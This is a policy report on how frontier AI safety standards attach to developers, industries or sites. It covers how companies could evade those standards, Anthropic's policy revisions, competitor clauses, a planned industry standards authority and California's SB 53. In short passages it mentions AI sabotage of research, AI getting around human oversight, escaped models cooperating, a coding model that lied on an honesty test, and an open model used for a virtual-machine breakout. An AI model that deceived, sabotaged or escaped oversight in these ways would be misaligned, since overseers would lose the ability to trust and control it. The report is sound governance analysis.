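# Safety standards for frontier AI set by developer, by industry or by site, and how they can be evaded

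## What a safety standard can be attached to: a developer, an industry or a site

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Definitions differ; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art. A few companies build such models, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Governments worry that the models could carry out large cyberattacks, act against their makers' intentions or help someone make a biological weapon. A safety standard is a rule about what a developer must do to reduce those risks, such as testing a model before release or protecting it from theft. The developer here is the legal entity that trains a frontier model or starts its training, which need not be the company whose name is on the product.

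Leading developers have written such rules for themselves in frontier AI frameworks, which are protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Lawmakers have begun to add binding rules. California's SB 53 holds each large developer to the framework it wrote, while the EU AI Act sets one list of duties for all providers of the most capable models. Each design can be evaded. Evasion means escaping a duty by changing legal form, timing or place while the risk stays the same, and much of it is lawful.

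### Whose practice, and which unit

People debating these rules often conflate two questions: where the baseline comes from and what has to meet it. The baseline is the level of safety practice against which a regulator measures compliance. It can come from the developer's own record, industry practice or a regulator's judgement. The unit that has to meet it can be a company, a corporate group, a model or a site.

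A standard can use the same figures nationwide and still be applied site by site, as in US clean-air law. Under one of that law's programmes, a chemical plant needs a permit if it emits, or could emit, 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). This is a per-site standard, which an authority applies and enforces separately at each place of work. An industry-wide standard has the same content for every developer it covers. The content of a per-developer standard is the company's own published policy or past practice, so it differs from company to company.

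In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that safety standards should attach to the company rather than the model. They point out that some dangers do not come from the features of any model. For example, a developer may guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign state steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its internal systems. They also see no workable test of when a model is new. Developers make models by fine-tuning older ones, combining them and building software around them, so a duty that starts with each new model invites disputes over which models count as new. Requiring the company to report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying avoids those disputes.

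A company's owners can quickly create another company, so a law may apply to the whole corporate group and count affiliates together. Two companies are affiliates when one controls the other or the same owner controls both.

### Three developers, three rules

In this invented example, three developers test each model before release: Alder for 8 weeks, Birch for 5 and Cedar for 2. The table shows how many weeks of testing different rules would require of each developer.

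| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (current practice) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| No developer may fall below its own past level | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Industry minimum of 5 weeks | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Both rules together | 8 | 5 | 5 | 18 |

The rule about past levels changes nothing on the day it takes effect, because it bars Alder from getting worse but does not require Cedar to improve. Under the industry minimum, Cedar must add 3 weeks and Alder may cut 3 of its 8. Alder might keep all 8 to protect its reputation, but no law would require it to.

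The total is 15 weeks under either rule, so the choice between them depends on where the danger comes from. If one badly tested model from any company could cause a catastrophe, Cedar's 2 weeks are the main problem and the minimum does more good. If Alder has by far the most capable model, its drop from 8 weeks to 5 may be the larger loss. If both rules apply, each developer must meet its own past level or 5 weeks, whichever is higher, and only Cedar has to do more than before.

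The 5-week figure is the average of the three developers' current practice, so a regulator could get it from a survey. But if Alder cut its testing to 5 weeks before the survey, the average would be (5 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 4, and the standard would fall for all three. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, rejects averaging in its blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). ARI would leave the minimum to the regulator's judgement, with input from industry, and would never let it fall below a level already set.

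### The penalty on strict developers

Alder chose 8 weeks when it was free to go back to 5. Once a law makes past practice binding, Alder is at a disadvantage because it was careful before anyone required it to be. It must spend 6 weeks more than Cedar on every release, and Cedar can sell its model in the meantime.

The problem gets worse if the baseline rises with practice. Suppose Alder wants to test one unusual model for 10 weeks. Ten weeks then becomes its new baseline, so it must test every later model for 2 weeks longer than before. This gives Alder an incentive never to exceed the requirement. Economists call this the ratchet effect, a term from planned economies, where a factory that beat its quota got a higher one the next year, so managers learned to hold output back.

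Under ARI's blueprint, a developer that demonstrates stronger measures can prompt the regulator to raise the minimum for all developers in a later cycle, so Alder's extra care would eventually become a requirement for Cedar too. This removes much of Alder's competitive disadvantage, but it also gives Cedar a reason to argue that Alder's extra weeks achieved nothing. The blueprint is an advocacy group's proposal, and we don't know how developers would behave under it.

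Weeks are a crude measure. If Alder found a way to learn in 3 weeks what used to take 8, a rule requiring 8 weeks would force it to waste 5. ARI allows for this by separating technical requirements, which may relax as safety science improves, from the margin of safety, which must not shrink.

### Coverage thresholds and training compute

A law has to specify which developers it covers before any baseline can apply to them. It usually sets a coverage threshold, an amount of computation, revenue or spending above which the rule applies. Thresholds are common outside AI. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of US banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which are supervised more closely than smaller banks.

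AI rules usually set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required reports above 10²⁶. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) explains that training compute is appealing because capabilities have tended to rise with it, it is easy to compare with a limit, and developers can estimate it before training begins and so prepare for the rule.

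The weakness of a compute threshold is that it treats compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. The compute used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A fixed threshold that once covered only frontier models therefore soon covers models well behind them. It also misses strong models that better methods produce with less compute. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that its training compute was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Models of that type also improve when they use more compute to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Bommasani and colleagues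 conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter, followed by closer scrutiny, and *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise treats it as a useful pre-screen.

Some drafters add a spending threshold. The final text of SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. ARI's blueprint uses the same two figures, but applies the $100 million threshold to the developer's total spending on training AI models in the past year. Requiring both thresholds to be met narrows a law's reach, as Bullock and colleagues observe. It also makes evasion easier, because a developer that stays under either one is not covered.

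### The ways out

Each design in the example can be evaded in its own way. Suppose that the rule about past levels is in force and Alder moves its staff and computers into a new company. The new company has no past level, so its required testing is 0 weeks instead of 8. If the 5-week minimum also applies, the requirement falls only to 5 weeks. The old company still has the 8-week duty but no models to test. It has become a shell entity, a company with few assets or activities of its own that holds a duty, a risk or a purchase for another. Alder could also use a shell to hold a risk, by placing a risky model in a company too poor to pay a fine.

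Cedar's best chance of putting off the 5-week minimum is an exemption for older models. Lawmakers often exempt what already exists from a new rule, or give it longer to comply, which is called grandfathering. A fair reason for this is that no developer can run pre-release tests on a model that is already on sale. But if Cedar keeps improving its exempt model and sells each version as an update, it may not meet the minimum for years.

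Under a per-site standard, if Alder owns a second laboratory with a record of 3 weeks, it can cut its duty from 8 weeks to 3 by moving the work there, without forming a new company. A chemical manufacturer would have to build or refit a plant to do this, whereas an AI developer mostly has to copy files and reassign people. Moving is therefore probably cheaper in AI than in the industries for which lawmakers designed per-site rules.

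A developer can also weaken its standard by changing its practice just before the baseline is set. If Alder knows that the regulator will record its practice next year, it can test for only 4 weeks that year. That one rushed release then shortens the testing required for every later release by 4 weeks. If the baseline is the developer's published policy, the developer can simply rewrite the policy. ARI claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years. ARI is campaigning for a law, so its account is partisan.

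A developer can also try to stay below the coverage threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a law that applies to any entity spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If Alder spends $1.2 billion, it could split the work among three companies at $400 million each, and the law would cover none of them unless it added up affiliates' spending. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could reach frontier capability without crossing a compute threshold, for instance by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or using more computation when the model answers.

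| Evasion route | Standard it works against | Legal position | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a new company | Per-developer, based on past practice | Lawful unless the rule carries the record over | Give the new company its affiliate's or predecessor's record |
| Rewrite the policy | Per-developer, based on published policy | Lawful unless a statute limits changes | A minimum that the developer does not write |
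| Cut practice before the baseline date | Past practice or an industry average | Lawful | An earlier baseline date, or a figure the regulator sets |
| Keep updating an older model | Any standard with grandfathering | Lawful within the exemption; a breach if the law treats the update as a new model | An end date for the exemption, or duties on the company as a whole |
| Move the work to another site | Per-site | Usually lawful | One figure for all of a company's sites |
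| Split spending among companies | Any standard with a spending or revenue threshold | Lawful if the law looks at each company alone | Count affiliates together |
| Reach the same capability with less training compute | Any standard with a compute threshold | Lawful | Add a test of capability |
| Put the risk in a thinly funded shell entity | Any standard that relies on fines or damages | Often lawful; a court may disregard the shell | Make the parent company liable |

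### When avoidance becomes breach

Most entries in the table are lawful avoidance, in which the developer arranges its affairs so that a duty does not apply. A breach is a failure to meet a duty that does apply. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that plans a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ to stay under it has avoided the rule, while one that uses 1.1 × 10²⁶ and reports 9 × 10²⁵ has breached it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, so an outsider may be unable to tell these cases apart. Bommasani and colleagues warn against letting companies decide alone whether a rule covers them, and cite earlier AI policy in New York as a sign that this can lead to widespread "null compliance".

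Lawmakers can make it illegal to evade a standard, and the clearest example is American trucking. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) can bar an unsafe trucking or bus company from interstate work. According to Mondaq's *Chameleon Carriers*, the rules did not at first expressly stop the owners from closing that company and forming another with a new registration number and a clean record. This is the same tactic as Alder's new company. Congress first gave the authorities power to act against a "pattern or practice" of avoiding compliance. In 2012 it also prohibited companies from using common ownership, management, control or family ties to hide a history of violations, and an FMCSA rule that year created proceedings to merge the safety records of linked companies.

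GAO, the audit office of Congress, looked at about 220 bus companies that the FMCSA had ordered out of service in fiscal years 2007 and 2008, and found that 20 of them, or 9 percent, had probably re-formed. It considered this an undercount, partly because it searched only for exact matches in the registration data. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that a later GAO screen flagged 1,136 new applicants in 2010 as suspected re-formed companies, compared with 759 in 2005.

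The prohibition has not ended the practice. Mondaq describes enforcement so far as "essentially nonexistent". Land Line's *‘60 Minutes’ exposes trucking’s chameleon carrier problem* reports that in April 2026 the head of the FMCSA was still speaking of a "front door problem", meaning that the agency has to stop such companies before they register.

Bad-faith restructuring should be easier to detect in AI. The FMCSA was receiving about 66,000 applications a year at the time of GAO's screen and lacked the staff to investigate them all. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States and expect it to be obvious among them. They also list existing legal tools for dealing with it. Veil piercing lets a court disregard the separation between a company and its owners. The integrated enterprise test in labour law treats closely linked companies as one employer,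 and banking regulation has tests of common control. A regulator that spots another Alder would still need a statute or a court to apply one of these tools to the testing duty.

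## Voluntary company policies and the plan for a common industry standard

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Thirteen organisations had published such frameworks by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Each framework sets a standard for a single developer, which judges its own compliance. Laws passed in California, New York and Illinois make some of these frameworks binding.

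### How a company's policy works as a standard

Such a framework is built on if-then commitments. The "if" is a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. The "then" is a list of safeguards that the developer must have in place once a model reaches the threshold. One threshold in the RSP concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic addresses this threshold with a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, limits on who may use the model without those filters, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy the model.

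Anthropic has to test its models to learn whether they have reached a threshold, and the results are often inconclusive. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic (2026) explained in a post on the third version of its policy that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, which did not resolve the uncertainty, partly because stronger models came out before such studies could finish.

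Anthropic also controls the text of its policy. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but no regulator or outside expert has to agree to it. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

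Anthropic loosened some parts of its standard at about the time they began to bind. The first version required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic later reported that it had finished one round three days late. The next version allowed six months, because the company wanted to avoid rushed testing. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards. It no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. Other revisions tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to approve the outside experts who review Anthropic's risk assessments. The looser requirements may have been sensible too, but Anthropic was setting a standard that it had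 to meet itself.

A developer can also keep its policy unchanged and dispute what it means. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how OpenAI classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026. On Gallagher's reading, this required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. In August 2025 xAI barred itself from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, and so is not a neutral judge. But nobody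 outside the companies had the authority to settle either dispute before release.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that pledge. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it believes the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low.

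| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
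| AI with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Publish its capabilities, the monitoring in place and the level of risk | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI that can automate the work of top research teams | Research on security, central records of AI development, tests of model behaviour, outside review of risk reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the AI itself |

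RAND, a US research institute, grades the security of model weights in levels up to 5, and level 4 would protect them from theft by states. Under its old policy, Anthropic expected to reach level 4 itself as its models grew more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the company now recommends level 4 to the industry without promising to reach it alone.

From October 2024, a footnote to the old pledge allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. The first version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional, and that Anthropic has reversed the starting point. It used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them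 if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when a company knows little about its rivals. Suppose the strong level is 8 weeks of testing and the weak level is 5. A company that knows its rivals test for 8 weeks will do the same under either policy. A company that can't tell what its rivals do will test for 8 weeks under the old policy and 5 under the new one.

Anthropic still has to delay a model in two situations, both involving AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

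- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it must match their safeguards before going ahead.

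One careless rival is enough to remove both duties. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar, the invented developers from earlier, are all about to build such a model, and Birch can show that its model is safe but Cedar can't. Alder has no duty to delay, because it has no lead and its competitors are not all careful. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision with the company.

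Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the danger that other developers' models already pose. Outside review is required only when a model reaches the research-automation threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

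### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's main defence is that it faces a collective action problem, in which a safeguard works only if every developer adopts it and any developer that adopts it alone is put at a disadvantage. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that ambiguous test results gave it a weak case for asking others to act, and that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also argues that a company could not provide some of the later safeguards alone. RAND considers its own security level 5 "currently not possible" and expects developers to need help from the national security community. Anthropic decided against defining its later safety levels so that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would defeat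 their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a further reason for it, which Gallagher quotes. The old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had reached a threshold could have forced a costly halt. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. But his account describes a general weakness of standards that developers set for themselves. If reaching a threshold triggers strict requirements, the company has a reason to deny that its model has reached it.

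Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to accept most of it. They think that if Anthropic had kept the pledge, it would have either fallen behind or used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They prefer that it dropped the pledge and explained why, and they note that it kept every safeguard already in place. But they think a pause by a leading developer would have been a credible warning, and that a report in which a company admits high risk and justifies the release anyway will not have the same effect. They also see a risk that other companies may follow Anthropic in dropping the pledge without adopting the new reports.

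The collective action argument justifies weaker promises only where keeping a stronger one alone would put a company at a significant disadvantage. Williams and Freund suggest two promises that Anthropic left out and could have kept without losing much ground to a rival: a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, and board approval before it releases any model above a set level of capability.

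### Clauses that let a competitor lower the standard

Anthropic's old footnote was one of several such clauses. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations measured their models' risk against that of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. They call this assessing marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. The other five companies' clauses, in their 2025 versions, work in different ways.

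| Company | What another developer's model can change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safeguards that OpenAI requires in the same area of risk |
| Google DeepMind | Its recommended security level, if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
| Meta | Whether its own model counts as a critical risk, since the threat must depend on that particular model |
| Microsoft | Its estimate of how much the model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
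| Amazon | Possibly whether its model reaches a threshold, since the model must add materially to public research and tools |

Under the conditions OpenAI set for using its clause, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. Despite these conditions, the clause drew criticism when it appeared, Fortune (2025) reported. The clause is part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

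In defense of these clauses, OpenAI argues that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the risk if a dangerous model is already available without safeguards. Anthropic argued under its old policy that lowering its safeguards in that situation would add only a little risk. Safeguards also take time and money, and a company may see no reason to spend them on safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer.

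In the invented example, Alder tests for 8 weeks, Birch for 5 and Cedar for 2, a total of 15. Suppose all three have equally capable models, and Alder and Birch adopt clauses that let them cut testing to one week more than the rival that tests least. If both do so, they test for 3 weeks each and the total falls to 8. If Cedar then cuts its testing to 1 week, the others can go down to 2, for a total of 5. Alder and Birch have remained more protective than Cedar, as OpenAI's clause requires of OpenAI, but Cedar's choices have determined how long all three test.

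OpenAI's condition about overall risk could stop this slide, but only if a company can tell whether the condition is met. Williams and colleagues break this assessment into three steps.

Developers struggle to tell whether their own models have reached the threshold, as happened with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, they may have to rely on published results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. A company that overestimates the rival's model will lower its own safeguards for no good reason.

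A company can't easily tell whether a rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. The rival may keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and using the model won't reveal them all. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to judge a rival's reliably.

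Whether total risk would stay about the same with a second unprotected model depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon, it would stay about the same only if the terrorist knows about the first unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For accidents, such as harmful health advice, the risk grows with the number of people exposed, so a second unprotected model adds to it. A second model also adds to the risk of models escaping human control. If one such model carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster, two carry about 2 percent (1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent, if the chances are independent). The risk could be higher if escaped models exchanged code or worked together.

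Even accurate assessments would not prevent the decline. If six companies each accept one 3 percent rise in total risk as too small to matter, the total rises by 19 percent (1.03⁶ ≈ 1.19), though no single decision looks reckless. Williams and colleagues also compare AI with aviation. They find it hard to imagine an airline telling its regulator that it should be allowed to relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people.

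Their brief analyses what the policies permit and does not report any company lowering its safeguards under such a clause. Companies have reasons not to do so. A reputation for safety helps attract customers and staff, and a company that has acknowledged a risk and then weakened its safeguards would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

### The planned standards authority and the White House accord

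If careful developers relax their standards because they can't rely on their rivals, an agreement among them is an obvious remedy. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US-led standards body that would test advanced models before their release. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that he wanted the government to oversee it, the industry to pay for it, and independent experts and representatives of open-source AI to staff it. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he expected it to need substantial funding to hire first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale testing.

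The essay prompted talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information first revealed the talks in September, in *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By 28 September, the name was reported as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

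The standards were still under discussion that month. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "potential concrete standards" and promised more news in the coming months. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, saw no consensus among the companies on what the rules should be. Not every leading developer supported the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against it in a phone call that summer.

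Meta did sign a broader and looser agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, along with Trump, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would appoint someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. CNA reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had already called for binding international safety rules in place of voluntary industry standards.

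### Why FINRA's rules bind

The model for the planned authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes breaches. It can do this because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally loses the right to do business with the public. By contrast, a developer that left a voluntary AI authority could go on training and selling models.

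An authority with few members also depends more on each member's fees. FINRA oversees about 3,000 firms and can expel one with little effect on its income. If three companies shared the cost of the AI authority equally, expelling one would cost it a third of its budget, so it would be least able to punish the companies with the most important models.

Congress could fill the gaps by requiring frontier developers to join and giving a federal agency the final say over the rules. Scripps News cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a similar arrangement in July 2026, with an independent AI regulator modeled on FINRA that would answer to the SEC.

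### Developers outside the agreement

Compulsory membership would bring in a reluctant American company such as Meta, but it would not reach developers abroad. Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, makes this objection to a federal law Anthropic has proposed, and it applies with more force to a voluntary body. GLM and Kimi are Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Provos argues that restrictions on release would bind law-abiding American companies while these models remained available offshore, and that nobody can recall weights once released. He also reports using GLM 5.2 to produce a complete break-out from a virtual machine, software meant to isolate programs from the computer they run on.

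How much this weakens a standard depends on the kind of harm, for the reasons Williams and colleagues give about competitor clauses. Provos's argument is strong for cyberattacks, because an attacker who can't use a protected American model may do nearly as well with an open one. It is weaker for accidents and loss of control, where each additional unprotected model adds to the danger, so each developer that complies reduces it. The answer for biological weapons is less clear. Provos cites a trial in which novices with access to AI models from mid-2025 did no better at the main laboratory task than novices with only the internet, but he accepts that newer models may change the result.

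To deal with foreign developers, Anthropic says that countries should harmonise their rules and that each developer should secure its models against the strongest attackers outside any credible agreement. Neither step makes an unwilling developer join. The authority could at least stop outsiders from weakening its members' safeguards by setting a minimum that does not depend on outsiders' practice. If members kept their competitor clauses instead, one unprotected release from abroad could give all of them grounds to lower their safeguards at once. The minimum would, however, leave members with a lasting cost disadvantage.

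### The antitrust question

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them. Provos explains how such rules could protect the companies that write them. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators. If the law requires the same of every serious challenger, a cost that Anthropic bears alone becomes a barrier to entry. The incumbents also have high prices to protect. By Provos's figures, Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens (units of text) and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, against $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM 5.2. This is a reason not to leave the rules to the incumbents, though it does not show that their concern for safety is insincere.

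US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and private standards can violate it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt makers of steel electrical conduit from antitrust liability after they packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. An agreement to test every AI model before release would be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because slowing down limits what the members produce. The companies' leaders have discussed both kinds of agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the industry should coordinate to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely".

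One reply is to have people outside the companies make the decisions. Hassabis's independent staff and open-source representatives would help, and so would Anthropic's suggestion that the rules spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Gallagher prefers the model of US accounting, in which a non-profit board of experts writes the standards and the SEC oversees the board. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for competing, government-licensed private regulators, so that no single group of companies would control the rules.

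Government supervision can also protect joint rules from antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the fixed commissions that stock exchanges imposed on their members, because the SEC could review those commissions. The case also supports Gomez's worry, since the supervised rule was a fixed price. An AI authority under federal oversight would be safer from lawsuits, but its rivals would depend on the overseeing agency to notice when a safety rule served mainly to keep them out.

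Congress could also change antitrust law, and Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have put forward a bill on this. A narrow exemption could let developers agree on tests and security measures while leaving them liable for fixing prices or shutting out competitors. Such an exemption would make joining the authority legally safer, but any developer could still refuse.

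## California, New York and Illinois: developers held to frameworks they write themselves

Complying with a state law is mandatory, unlike joining a private standards authority. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. Each developer still writes its own framework, so the law makes policies like those of Anthropic and OpenAI binding without specifying their contents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

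SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that legislators dropped several of the earlier bill's most disputed parts, including a shutdown switch for every covered model, safety duties that began before training, and annual outside audits. They also cut the fines. SB 1047 set them at up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model trained with $100 million of compute. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

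After the veto, Newsom commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose enough for others to check.

### Who has to write a framework

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and adds 3 × 10²⁵ afterwards, the law applies because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. A developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages, though it can still use methods that need less training compute.

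Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the fines fall on large frontier developers.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
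| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about compliance with its framework |
| Publish a framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Face fines under SB 53 | No | Yes |

Because the revenue test uses the previous year's sales, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a frontier model without writing a framework. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, so an established company can't avoid the duty by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. But the subsidiary would write its own framework, and SB 53 doesn't require it to copy the parent company's. In the invented example, Alder tests its models for 8 weeks. If it moved its work to a new subsidiary, SB 53 would cover the subsidiary from the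 start, but the subsidiary could promise only 2 weeks of testing.

The compute threshold will also become outdated. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The definitions change only if the legislature acts on the recommendations. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change them directly.

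### What the framework must contain

A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten matters, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards. The framework must also cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

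California's law doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous, how long testing should last or how strong safeguards should be. A developer must explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but need not adopt any particular standard. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI produces rules that become accepted practice, the law might require even developers outside the authority to explain how they address those rules.

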